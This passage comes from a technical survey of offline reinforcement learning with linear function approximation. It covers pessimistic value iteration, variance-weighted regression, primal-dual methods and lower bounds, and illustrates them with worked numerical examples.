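4. **Greedy choice.** Let π̂ₕ take the action with the largest Q̂ₕ(s,a), and let V̂ₕ(s) be that largest value.

Since Λₕ is roughly nΣ plus the ridge term, the square root in the penalty is roughly √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ/n), the least-squares error bar. Under a Gaussian prior on the coefficients and unit noise, φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ is also the posterior variance of the prediction φᵀw. The ridge term keeps the penalty finite when Σ is singular. A feature vector of length 1 orthogonal to everything in the data gets a penalty of β/√λ, and if this exceeds H, truncation sets its score to 0. Each step inverts a d×d matrix and evaluates every action at each recorded next state, so the total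 work grows linearly with n.

The earlier three-action problem, with a1 = (1,0), a2 = (0,1) and a3 = (0.8,0.6), illustrates the decisions in the simplest case, H = 1. The true mean rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.76, which are linear in the features with coefficients (0.5, 0.6). The example uses β = 1, λ = 1 and noise-free observations. The mixed dataset contains 950 plays of a1 and 50 of a2, and the other contains 1,000 plays of a1 alone.

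| Action | Estimate, mixed data | Penalty | Score | Estimate, a1 only | Penalty | Score before truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| a2 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| a3 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

With mixed data the learner plays a3, the best action, although a3 never appears in the data. Pessimism can also lead to a worse choice. The action a2 is truly better than a1, but it scores lower because it was played only 50 times, so a learner without access to a3 would choose a1 and lose 0.1.

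When the data contain only a1, the learner copies the expert by choosing a1 and loses 0.26 relative to a3. More recordings of a1 would not change this, because the penalty on a3 can never fall below 0.6. A greedy learner would make the same choices in both cases because the data are noise-free. The penalty matters when noise can make an action look better than it is.

The erratic driver's data illustrate the backward pass. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 episodes in exactly the expected proportions, again with β = 1 and λ = 1. At step 3, (road, keep) appears 729 times with reward 1, so the estimate is 729/730, the penalty is 1/√730 ≈ 0.037, and keeping scores 0.96. Swerving scores 0 after truncation, as does any action in the ditch. At step 2, (road, keep) appears 810 times, each with target 1 + 0.96, and scores 1.92. At step 1 it scores 2.89. The learner therefore always keeps, which earns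 3. Its estimate is too low by 0.11, and nearly all of that gap is the sum of the three penalties.

### The bound and its proof

The proof needs one condition on the penalty: with probability at least 1−δ, it is at least as large as the regression error everywhere,

| φ(s,a)ᵀŵₕ − ( rₕ(s,a) + 𝔼[V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)] ) | ≤ Γₕ(s,a) for all s, a and h.

When this holds, the score before truncation lies between the true backup of V̂ₕ₊₁ minus 2Γₕ and the true backup itself. The backup lies between 0 and H−h+1, so the upper cap never takes effect, and raising a negative score to 0 cannot lift it above the backup. It follows that

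0 ≤ ιₕ(s,a) ≤ 2Γₕ(s,a) for all s, a and h.

The three-term split finishes the argument. Since ιₕ is never negative, the spurious correlation is at most zero. The optimization error is at most zero because π̂ is greedy. Only the intrinsic uncertainty remains, and it is at most 2∑ₕ 𝔼_π[Γₕ]. Hence

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β ∑ₕ 𝔼_π[ √( φ(s,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s,a) ) ].

The right-hand side is 2β times the summed width along the comparison policy's path, so it leaves out state-action pairs off that path, however badly the data cover them. Jin and colleagues state the result for the optimal policy, but the proof doesn't use optimality, so the bound holds for every comparison policy at once, including the expert, whose widths are small in its own data. For the erratic driver's dataset and the always-keep policy, the bound is 2 × (0.033 + 0.035 + 0.037) ≈ 0.21, whereas the actual loss is zero.

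The theorem also makes weak assumptions about how the data were collected. Rewards and next states must come from the true MDP, but the recorded actions can be arbitrary. They may depend on earlier episodes, as in a log from an expert who improved over time, or even come from an adversary.

### How large β has to be

Jin and colleagues prove the condition on the penalty for β = c·dH·√log(2dHn/δ), where c is an absolute constant. The factor H appears because the regression targets can be as large as H. One factor √d comes from estimating d coefficients, and the other comes from reusing the data. Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, explain the second √d as follows.

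If V̂ₕ₊₁ were a fixed function, a standard concentration inequality would give β of order H√d. But V̂ₕ₊₁ depends on the data used in the regression at step h, because the recorded states at step h+1 supply that regression's targets and are also the inputs to the regression that produced V̂ₕ₊₁. The proof must therefore cover every function the algorithm could have produced. Each such function depends on d coefficients and the d×d matrix inside the penalty, so the logarithm of the number of functions to check grows like d². This logarithm enters β², so β is proportional to d.

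Splitting the data avoids the problem. If the learner divides the n trajectories into H groups and uses a separate group for each step, V̂ₕ₊₁ is independent of the data at step h, and β of order √d·H suffices. Each regression then has only n/H trajectories, which widens the error bars by a factor of √H. Jin and colleagues calculate that splitting tightens the error bound when H is smaller than d.

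Under single-policy coverage the summed width takes a simple form. Suppose that for some constant c′, every Λₕ is at least I + c′nΣ_π in every direction, where Σ_π is the comparison policy's own feature covariance. This roughly says that the relative condition number κ(π) is at most 1/c′. The average of √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ) under π is then at most √(d/(c′n)). Summing over H steps and multiplying by β gives a loss of order

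d^{3/2} H² / √n,

up to logarithms. If the comparison policy uses only a few feature directions, so that Σ_π has a small constant rank, the dependence on d drops from d^{3/2} to d.

With d = 10 and H = 10, the bound is about 3,160/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since a return is at most 10, the bound is informative only beyond about 100,000 trajectories, and it falls to 1 at ten million. In the erratic-driver calculation, β = 1 already gives a sensible policy from 1,000 episodes, which suggests that the worst case is far from typical, though the theorem does not apply for such a small β.

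### A lower bound that matches up to β

Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can remove the summed width. For every algorithm there are a linear MDP, a start state and a dataset for which the expected ratio

( J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ) / ∑ₕ 𝔼_π⋆[ √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ) ]

is at least an absolute constant, where π⋆ is the optimal policy.

The hard example has a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start state, action b₁ leads to the good state with probability p₁, b₂ with probability p₂, and every other action with probability min(p₁, p₂). The good state gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, the bad state gives 0, and the learner cannot leave either one. Actions after the first step have no effect, so the problem is to tell whether p₁ or p₂ is larger.

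Suppose the data contain each of the actions b₁ and b₂ m times. If p₁ and p₂ differ by about 1/√m, m outcomes of each action are not enough to tell them apart reliably, so any algorithm picks the wrong action with substantial probability in one of the two cases. The resulting loss is (H−1)/√m. The summed width along the best path is also of order H/√m, because the optimal first action appears m times and the good state appears at least about m/4 times at every later step.

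The upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 2β, which is of order dH. Much of the later work tries to close that gap or to weaken the coverage needed to keep the width small.

### Weighting the regression by variance

Ordinary ridge regression treats every recorded transition as equally noisy. Often they are not. A transition that always leads to the same state has a target without noise, while one that leads to either a very good or a very bad state has a target whose standard deviation can approach H/2. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) brought this information into pessimistic value iteration by dividing each squared residual by an estimate of the variance of the next state's value. Transitions with predictable outcomes then count for more. The matrix in the penalty becomes

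Λ^σₕ = ∑ φφᵀ/σ̂² + λI,

with each σ̂² between 1 and H². After the division the noise has constant size, so β no longer needs a factor H. The horizon enters only through the variances, and since none exceeds H², the new penalty is never worse than the old one by more than a constant.

Xiong and colleagues found a gap in that paper's proof, which ignored the dependence between V̂ₕ₊₁ and the data at step h. The proof would work if data at different steps were independent, but they are dependent because a demonstrator's episodes run from start to finish. Xiong and colleagues fix this by splitting V̂ₕ₊₁ into the optimal value V⋆ₕ₊₁ and the remainder V̂ₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁. The optimal value is a fixed function, so its regression error is of order H√d times the width, without the extra √d. The remainder still needs the argument over all possible functions, which adds the √d, but it shrinks as n grows and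 eventually contributes little. Since V⋆ appears only in the proof, the only change to the algorithm is that β is smaller by a factor of √d.

To add the weights, the learner needs variance estimates that are independent of the main data. Xiong and colleagues run ordinary pessimistic value iteration on a second dataset and regress both the resulting value and its square on the features. The variance is the predicted square minus the square of the prediction. This at most doubles the data required. The final bound is

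J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ C√d ∑ₕ 𝔼_π⋆[ √( φᵀ(Λ^σₕ)⁻¹φ ) ],

up to logarithms, with the true variances of V⋆ in the weights. They prove a lower bound of the same form for n above order d⁴, so the result is optimal for large samples. With one feature per state-action pair, the dependence on the horizon falls from H² to H^{3/2}. If there are only M distinct feature vectors, a variant without variance weights replaces √d by √log M.

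The smaller β requires the data to cover every feature direction, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the data covariance must be positive at every step. The proof needs this because the remainder must be small at every state, not just along one path. It also requires n to exceed order d²H⁶/λ_min. If no feature vector is longer than 1, λ_min is at most 1/d, so for d = 10 and H = 10 the threshold is at least a billion trajectories, ignoring constants. The version without variance weights needs only d²H²/λ_min, which is at least 100,000 trajectories in the same example. Demonstrations from a competent expert usually have λ_min = 0, so neither theorem applies to them. Plain pessimistic value iteration, with its larger β, still has a guarantee in that case.

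### Pessimism about the start state only

Subtracting a penalty at every step makes the score Q̂ₕ a linear function minus a square root, so it is no longer linear in the features. This is not a problem in a linear MDP, but under Bellman completeness alone the regression one step earlier may have to fit a target that no linear function matches. Che presents this as the reason to look for another form of pessimism when the linear MDP assumption fails. The alternative is to keep a set of linear value functions that fit the data and score each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it.

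Tengyang Xie and co-authors developed this idea in 2021 for the value of the start state alone. For each candidate policy π′, collect the value functions whose Bellman errors for π′ are small on the data, and let low(π′) be the smallest return that any of them predicts from the start state. The learned policy π̂ is the one with the largest low(π′). If the set always contains the true Q-function of π′, then low(π′) ≤ J(π′), and two steps give the guarantee:

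J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − low(π̂) ≤ J(π) − low(π).

The last difference involves only the comparison policy π. By the identity for predicted returns, it equals the sum of the expected Bellman errors along π's path, and coverage of π controls this sum. Intermediate states need no separate penalties, and the value functions stay linear.

According to Xiong and colleagues, this removes the extra √d of pessimistic value iteration, but the guarantee is purely information-theoretic. The learner would have to solve a minimization for every policy and then maximize over all policies. Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation*, call the method computationally intractable. Xie and co-authors also proposed a practical version with a slower rate, but two later papers disagree about that rate for linear functions.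 Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, report that it needs on the order of ε⁻⁵ samples for a loss of ε. Gabbianelli, Neu and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, give ε⁻⁵ for general function classes and ε⁻³ for linear ones. Both rates are worse than the ε⁻² of pessimistic value iteration. Halving the target loss multiplies the data needed by 4 under ε⁻², by 8 under ε⁻³ and by 32 under ε⁻⁵.

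An actor-critic method by Andrea Zanette and co-authors, also from 2021, makes the idea computable for episodic problems. In each round, the critic evaluates the current policy pessimistically by replacing each regression solution ŵₕ with ŵₕ + ξₕ. It chooses the perturbations ξₕ that make the start-state value as low as possible, subject to ξₕᵀΛₕξₕ ≤ β². The actor then multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its pessimistic value and renormalizes. Running enough rounds makes the optimization error negligible, which takes more computing time but no additional data.

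In a one-step problem with a single feature vector φ, the lowest possible φᵀ(ŵ + ξ) is φᵀŵ − β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the same score as before. The two penalties differ when errors on several pairs cancel. In the earlier example, the data contain only (1,0), and the comparison policy meets (1,1) and (1,−1) equally often. With 1,000 recordings, a separate penalty for each pair is about β, but a penalty on the start-state value depends on the average feature vector, (1,0), and is only about 0.03β. Neu and Okolo (2024), in *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent*, therefore say that the actor-critic method needs the data to cover only the comparison policy's mean feature vector.

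The method reaches a loss of ε with order ε⁻² samples and avoids the extra factor of √d that pessimistic value iteration incurs by reusing data. Xiong and colleagues point out that its bound depends on the number of actions, whereas pessimistic value iteration can handle infinitely many, and that its dependence on the horizon is not optimal when returns range up to H. The method also doesn't carry over to discounted problems without a fixed end, because the critic would have to solve a fixed-point equation for an estimated transition operator, which Neu and Okolo consider computationally unworkable.

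### Primal-dual methods

Gabbianelli and colleagues wanted a method for these infinite-horizon problems whose running time grows linearly with the size of the dataset. They start from the linear program for MDPs, which optimizes over occupancies instead of value functions. It maximizes expected reward subject to a flow constraint: the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted probability of arriving there. The program has one variable per state-action pair, which is too many for large problems.

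In a linear MDP, both the expected reward and the distribution of next states depend on the occupancy only through its average feature vector m, which has d entries. For a policy π and a linear Q-function with coefficients θ, let θ′ be the coefficients of its backup under π, and let V_θ(s₁) be the value that θ predicts at the start state. The method looks for a saddle point of

(1−γ)V_θ(s₁) + mᵀ(θ′ − θ),

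choosing m and π to make it large and θ to make it small. If m is π's true average feature vector, the expression equals π's return for every θ, by the same identity that links predicted returns to Bellman errors. If m is some other vector, a suitable θ makes the expression arbitrarily low. The minimization over θ thus plays the role of pessimism, and the algorithm has no explicit penalty.

The vector θ′ is unknown, and the data come from the expert instead of π. Substituting m = Σb solves both problems, since

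mᵀ(θ′ − θ) = 𝔼_D[ bᵀφ(s,a)·( r + γV_θ(s′) − φ(s,a)ᵀθ ) ],

and a single recorded transition gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. The learner can update b without ever computing Σ.

The algorithm repeatedly takes one step on b, then runs an inner loop on θ with fresh samples. The outer and inner loops each take roughly ε⁻² steps, so the total is roughly ε⁻⁴ samples, and halving the loss takes 16 times the data. The running time is proportional to n·d·A, where A is the number of actions. A variant covers average reward over an endless run, and Gabbianelli and colleagues found no earlier offline guarantee for that setting.

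If the learner doesn't know Σ, the coverage measure in the bound is mᵀΣ⁻²m, where m is the comparison policy's average feature vector. For a3 and the mixed data, this is about 145, compared with 7.9 for the less strict measure mᵀΣ⁻¹m. A second version of the algorithm has a bound that depends on mᵀΣ⁻¹m, but the learner must know Σ in advance. Both versions need an upper bound on the coverage to set the allowed size of b.

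Two papers from 2024 recovered the ε⁻² rate. Hong and Tewari avoid the inner loop by limiting m to bounded combinations of recorded feature vectors, which lets the algorithm reuse the same data at every iteration. The algorithm needs on the order of C²d³/((1−γ)²ε²) samples, where C is the single-policy concentrability. The learner must know C and the reward function beforehand.

Neu and Okolo estimate the transitions once by least squares, run gradient ascent on m, and subtract a small multiple of mᵀΛ⁻¹m at each update, where Λ is the ridge-regularized covariance, averaged over the data. This term resembles the penalty of pessimistic value iteration, squared and applied to the average feature vector, though they introduced it to keep the iterates from growing. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their loss is of order

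( mᵀΛ⁻¹m + 1 ) · d / ( (1−γ)√n ),

and the learner needs no advance bound on coverage. The running time grows like n², because the number of iterations and the cost of each one are both proportional to n. A learner that did know the coverage could tune the algorithm to replace mᵀΛ⁻¹m by its square root.

Linear programs also work with general function classes. Ozdaglar and colleagues use them to obtain a 1/√n rate under single-policy concentrability, but their function class must contain the ratio of the comparison policy's occupancy to the data distribution, and they add an assumption similar to completeness. Fitting this ratio is an extra modelling task that is unnecessary in linear MDPs.

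### The best rates as of 2026

The table compares the bounds in common terms, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here m is again the comparison policy's average feature vector.

| Method | Loss, or how it shrinks with n | Coverage required | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic value iteration (Jin and colleagues) | dH × summed width | comparison policy's feature vectors | linear in n |
| Variance-weighted (Xiong and colleagues) | √d × variance-weighted width | all feature directions, and n above d²H⁶/λ_min | linear in n |
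| Start-state pessimism (2021) | 1/√n | comparison policy only | no efficient algorithm |
| Pessimistic actor-critic (2021) | 1/√n | average vector m only | efficient, episodic problems |
| Primal-dual (Gabbianelli and colleagues) | 1/n^{1/4} | m, through Σ⁻² | linear in n |
| Feature-occupancy ascent (Neu and Okolo) | (mᵀΛ⁻¹m + 1)·d/((1−γ)√n) | average vector m only | quadratic in n |

The variance-weighted bound is the sharpest of these for episodic linear MDPs, and a lower bound matches it for large samples. Expert demonstrations rarely meet the conditions of the variance-weighted bound, so plain pessimistic value iteration and the actor-critic method provide the useful guarantees for them. For discounted problems, Neu and Okolo's result has the best combination of rate and coverage.

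All of these rates assume the linear model is exact. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that when the features are wrong, a pessimistic learner fits the wrong function with confidence, no matter how good the coverage is.

Much less is settled for small samples. Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings. Their monograph concentrates on tabular MDPs, where optimal bounds without large sample-size thresholds are recent. For linear features, the gap between the bound with β of order dH and the lower bound remains wherever the smallest eigenvalue is zero or n is below the variance-weighted threshold. Even above that threshold, the bounds match only for the hardest problems in the class. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* left open whether any algorithm can be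 optimal on each individual linear MDP.

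## Why coverage and linear value functions can still be too little

Pessimistic value iteration relies on the linear MDP assumption, which constrains the whole transition law. Features designed to predict returns need not satisfy it. A more natural assumption is that the Q-functions are linear and the data cover the features well. These conditions are enough in a one-step problem, because least squares then estimates every value accurately from a number of samples proportional to d. Over longer horizons, learning can fail badly under these conditions, even if the dataset records every reward.

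### A regression error that doubles at every step

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assumed that the Q-function of every policy is exactly linear and that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 1/d at every step. That eigenvalue cannot be larger, because the d eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most 1 when no feature vector is longer than 1. They proved that, even under these conditions, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's return to within a constant error.

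In their hard MDP, each step has k = d/2 ordinary states and one hub, and there are two actions. In an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next step's hub, and action 2 leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same number. Every episode starts in the first hub, and each hub always leads to the next. Each ordinary state-action pair has its own coordinate in the feature vector. The hub's feature vector is the sum of the k coordinates for action 1, divided by √k to give it length 1. If action 1 is worth x in every ordinary state, linearity makes the hub worth kx/√k = √k·x.

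Ordinary states give zero reward until the last step, when the reward is +1 or −1 with mean r₀. The hubs have fixed rewards, proportional to r₀, that make every policy's Q-function linear. Every policy has return 0 if r₀ = 0 and return 1 if r₀ = k^(−H/2). The dataset contains all state-action pairs at ordinary states equally often but never a hub, so in the data the two cases differ only by a tiny bias in the last-step rewards. Detecting a bias of b in a coin takes on the order of 1/b² tosses, which here is k^H.

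Suppose d = 8 and H = 10, so that k = 4 and √k = 2, and the dataset has 10,000 transitions per step. At step 10, each of the eight coefficients is an average of about 1,250 rewards of ±1, so its typical error is 0.028. The hub's predicted value is half the sum of four coefficients with independent errors, so its typical error is also 0.028. At step 9, action 1 leads to the hub from all four ordinary states, so the four regression targets share the same error. Half the sum of four equal errors is twice one of them, so the error in the hub's predicted value doubles to 0.057. It doubles again at each of the eight remaining steps and reaches about 14.5 at the start, where the learner has to distinguish a return of 0 from a return of 1. Reducing the error to 0.25 would take about 34 million transitions per step, or about 35 trillion with H = 20.

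The least-squares estimate is correct on average, and its error comes entirely from variance. The lower bound holds for every algorithm, so using a different estimator cannot avoid it.

The usual measure of feature coverage, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, does not reveal the problem, since it is only 8 for the hub at every step. It bounds the error of one regression. In a linear MDP the backups pass that error on without enlarging it, but here they enlarge it. Suppose the learner estimates that the next hub is worth x. The true backup of this estimate is x for action 1 in an ordinary state and r + x for the current hub, where r is the hub's reward. A linear function must make the hub worth twice as much as the ordinary states, so r + x would have to equal 2x, which holds only if x has the correct value, r. The backup of any wrong estimate is therefore not linear. Since the data contain only ordinary states, least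 squares fits those and doubles the error at the hub.

The same MDP makes policy learning hard if we add a first step where one action gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, while the other leads into the original MDP, whose value is either 0 or 1. A learner that cannot tell which value is correct has to guess, and a wrong guess gives a policy whose value is 0.5 below optimal.

Wang and colleagues also built a version with random transitions and a deterministic reward at only two states in the last step, so errors about transitions can multiply as errors about rewards can. They proved another exponential lower bound for data that a fixed policy collected, rather than an artificial dataset. This bound uses a weaker linearity assumption, because a learner can always evaluate the policy that produced its data.

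Two further conditions prevent the multiplication: completeness for the policy being evaluated and mild distribution shift. Suppose that, at each step, the covariance of the next features under the policy is at most Cₕ times the data covariance in every direction. The bound on the squared error then contains the product of all the Cₕ. If each Cₕ is 1.1, the product over ten steps is 2.6, but in the example above each Cₕ is about 4 and the product is about a million. Expert data therefore let a learner evaluate the expert and policies very close to it, but the allowed difference shrinks as the horizon grows.

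### Data from states that no policy reaches

The dataset in this example never includes the hub, where every episode starts, so the density ratio is infinite. All-policy concentrability rules out such gaps, but Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that it is still not enough when only the optimal Q-function is realizable. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), even under the stronger assumption that the Q-functions of all policies are realizable.

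In a three-step version of their example, the learner first chooses between a safe action, which leads to a state with reward 3/8, and a risky one, which leads to a random middle state. Each middle state leads to a final state X, Y or Z, where X has reward 1 and Y has reward 0. Only some of the middle states are reachable, and the learner does not know which. Reachable middle states lead to X or Y, and unreachable ones lead to Z or Y. The learner has to decide which of two possible environments it is in.

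| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that the gamble can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of the gamble | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded transitions from middle states into X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

The gamble is worse than the safe action in world 1 and better in world 2. The dataset samples the middle states uniformly, whether or not they are reachable, which makes the overall frequencies the same in both worlds (last row). The reward at Z would show which world the data came from, but no recorded transition starts at Z. Concentrability still holds because no policy can reach Z, and the coefficient is at most 16.

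The value function does not help identify the reachable states, because all middle states have the same value within each world. The learner can make progress only by seeing the same middle state several times, which rarely happens when there are many of them. Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states. With the two possible Q-functions as features, this is a linear problem with d = 2 and H = 3. The number of samples needed therefore grows without limit as S increases, even though the dimension, horizon and coverage coefficient stay fixed. A learner that could act in the environment could solve the problem by trying the gamble a few dozen times.

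Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage. If the dataset contained only reachable middle states, the share of transitions into X would directly give the value of the gamble. The unreachable states add misleading data, and concentrability does not rule them out because it only limits how rare a reachable pair may be in the dataset.

Over-coverage also has a weaker form, in which policies generate all the data. Foster and colleagues replaced Z with further layers of middle states, so the probability that a policy reaches the revealing state halves with each layer. The number of samples must then be at least on the order of S^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, or exponential in the concentrability coefficient or in 1/(1−γ).

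This construction needs random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, a single recorded transition gives the exact backup of any candidate function, and concentrability with a realizable Q⋆ is then enough. The construction also fails under Munos's 2003 condition on next states, because the dataset would have to include Z. Completeness also rules it out. In world 2, the backup of world 1's value function is 1/2 at reachable middle states and 1/6 at unreachable ones, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of reachable states.

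### What complete trajectories add

Foster and colleagues left open whether the lower bound survives if the learner receives whole episodes instead of separate transitions. It does not survive in their three-step example, because episodes that begin with the gamble pass only through reachable middle states and end at X either a quarter or half of the time, a frequency the learner can easily measure.

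Volodymyr Tkachuk, Gellért Weisz and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2024 that trajectories are enough to learn a near-optimal policy when every policy's Q-function is linear and the data satisfy all-policy concentrability. Tkachuk and colleagues then reduced the number of trajectories needed and extended the result to policy evaluation in a COLT 2026 paper.

Their method starts from the states that break the linear MDP, where every action leads to nearly the same return by different routes. For each state s, define

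spread(s) = max over π, a and a′ of Q^π(s,a) − Q^π(s,a′).

Letting the expert act wherever the spread is below a small threshold α changes a policy's return by at most Hα, because the choice of action hardly matters there. The modified MDP is linear, but its coefficients can grow in proportion to 1/α.

Regression in the modified MDP needs a target that jumps over the skipped states. Suppose a trajectory visits two skipped states after step h. The target for step h is then

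rₕ + rₕ₊₁ + rₕ₊₂ + maxₐ Q̂ₕ₊₃(sₕ₊₃, a).

The target uses the expert's recorded actions and rewards in the skipped states, so nothing in those states has to be linear. The learner cannot build this target from separate transitions, because it would not know which recorded reward followed which.

The learner does not know the spread, and estimating it seems at least as hard as the original problem. But because Q-functions are linear, a limited set of vectors per step describes the spread well enough. The set has about 50 vectors for d = 10, and its size grows only slightly faster than d. The learner tries every choice of these vectors. For each one, it runs the regressions backwards and discards the choice if the value functions that fit the data differ too much on the recorded pairs. Of the remaining choices, it picks the one with the highest predicted return and acts greedily.

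Picking the highest prediction is safe here, even though it looks like the opposite of pessimism. Because the data cover every policy, each surviving prediction is close to the return of some real policy, so none can exceed the optimal return by much.

This rule doesn't work for evaluation, because the policy being evaluated need not be the best one. Each survivor instead gives an estimate of the return of a mixed policy, which follows the evaluated policy except in some states, where it follows the expert. By the performance difference lemma, the gap between the two policies' returns depends only on the difference between their values under the mixed policy's Q-function, which the learner has estimated. The learner picks the survivor with the smallest average difference over the recorded states. Computing this difference requires the expert's action probabilities, which are known if a company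 logged its own control program but not if the expert was a human driver.

For an error of ε, the number of trajectories is of the order of

C³H⁷d³/ε² for policy learning, and C⁵H⁷d³/ε² for evaluation,

where C is the all-policy concentrability coefficient. With C = H = d = 10 and ε = 1, this is ten trillion trajectories for learning and a quadrillion for evaluation, ignoring constants and logarithms. These results therefore establish that the problem is not exponentially hard, and little more. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for either task, and expert demonstrations rarely satisfy all-policy concentrability.

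Learning efficiently from trajectories also depends on all policies' Q-functions being linear. Tkachuk and colleagues report a 2024 result by Zeyu Jia and co-authors that if only the evaluated policy's Q-function belongs to the function class, the number of trajectories must grow exponentially with the horizon, even under all-policy concentrability.

### Knowing the values without knowing what to do

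Data from a good expert usually cover one policy well, which is called single-policy coverage. If the function class also contains Q⋆ and satisfies Bellman completeness, a learner can narrow Q⋆ down to a small set of candidates that all fit the data. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) showed in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that the learner may still be unable to choose a good policy, even if the class contains only four functions.

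At the start of their example, the learner chooses between actions u and v. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. The other pays 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. The learner knows neither which action is which nor which middle states belong to which group. Every state in group A leads to a final state s_A, and every state in group B leads to s_B. The last action pays as follows, or the same with x and y swapped:

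| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_A | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| s_B | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The expert chooses u and v equally often and always plays z at the end. The optimal policy goes to group B and plays z, so its density ratio is at most 2. Under optimal play both final states are worth 1, so every middle state is also worth 1. The only unknowns in Q⋆ are which first action is better by Δ and whether x or y is the bad action, which gives four candidates. The set of these four candidates is closed under backups.

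The data never contain x or y. Choosing randomly between them at s_A gives an average reward of −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from z, so the learner should always play z. It then gets 1 in group B and 0 in group A, and must find out which first action leads to group B. It can learn this from the first rewards, but only after about 1/Δ² samples. It could also match a transition from the start into a middle state with another that begins in that state, but such matches are unlikely before it has about √S samples. With Δ = 0.001 and a trillion states, both methods take on the order of a million samples. Until then the learner can only guess, and loses a little over 0.5 on average.

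Ordinarily, a learner that cannot tell apart two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only Δ by choosing the wrong one. Here it can lose more, because the Q⋆-value of the wrong first action is the expected return if the agent then picks the good action at s_A, and the learner does not know which action that is.

Whole episodes would be enough to solve this example, because each records where its first action led. Liu and colleagues extended the construction to trajectories and proved that the number of trajectories needed is at least of the order of the smallest of 2^H, √S and 1/Δ², divided by a polynomial in H.

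The lower bound does not apply to classes that satisfy *linear* Bellman completeness, which must hold for all weighted sums of the features. Suppose the features are the candidate Q-functions. At the last step, the sum of the function in the table and its swapped version is (−1, −1, 0) at s_A and (−2, −2, 2) at s_B, with maxima 0 and 2. The backup of this sum is therefore 0 at states in group A and 2 at states in group B, but the two groups have identical features. Linear completeness would require features that separate the groups, and those features would give the learner the information it needs.

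This agrees with a 2024 result by Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra, who showed that linear completeness and single-policy coverage are enough. Che lists the result as also requiring linear, deterministic rewards. The four-function example is therefore a warning mainly about nonlinear classes such as neural networks, where completeness restricts the transitions much less.

Liu and colleagues use the example to separate two sources of loss. Let F be the set of candidate Q-functions that fit the data. For any η > 0, their algorithm satisfies

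J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ decision difficulty(η) + η · estimation error.

The estimation error is the largest squared average Bellman error of any function in F along the optimal policy's path. Under completeness and single-policy coverage, it shrinks like C/n. The decision difficulty is the value of a game in which the learner picks a policy, possibly at random, and an opponent picks an MDP M whose optimal Q-function is in F. The opponent's payoff is the learner's suboptimality in M, minus η times the largest squared Bellman error that any function in F has in M along M's optimal path.

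In the four-function example, the candidates disagree by Δ along the optimal path, so the estimation error is at most Δ². The decision difficulty stays near 0.5 unless η is on the order of 1/Δ².

The split also affects how a learner should be pessimistic. Suppose one candidate gives action x the value 1 and action y the value 0, while another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Under a common rule, the learner picks the candidate with the lowest optimal value, here the second, and takes its best action, y. If the first candidate is the true one, the learner loses 1. If it instead scores each action by its lowest value across the candidates, it chooses x and loses at most 0.02. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues extends this safer choice to longer problems, where the candidates do not directly give the value of an arbitrary policy.

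The decision difficulty stays small if the best action beats all others by a clear margin in every state, if the set of available features is curved so that near-optimal actions resemble the optimal one, or if the objective penalizes straying from a reference policy. With the penalty, the number of samples needed for a loss of ε falls from the earlier ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻², where the loss includes the penalty.

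### Evaluating one policy when only its own Q-function is linear

The lower bound that Tkachuk and colleagues cite rules out a general evaluation guarantee based on density ratios when only the target policy's Q-function is realizable. Amortila and colleagues found a different measure of coverage that can still identify when least-squares temporal-difference evaluation succeeds. This classical method solves for all the coefficients at once instead of working backwards through the steps.

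In a discounted problem, let φ be the features of a recorded pair and φ′ the features of the next state with an action drawn from the target policy π. If Q^π = φᵀθ, then φᵀθ equals the expected value of r + γφ′ᵀθ. Multiplying by φ and averaging over the data gives the linear system

Aθ = b, with A = 𝔼_D[ φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ ] and b = 𝔼_D[ φr ].

The method replaces both averages by their estimates from the data and solves for θ. Let φ₀ be π's average feature vector at the start of an episode. The feature-dynamics coverage is

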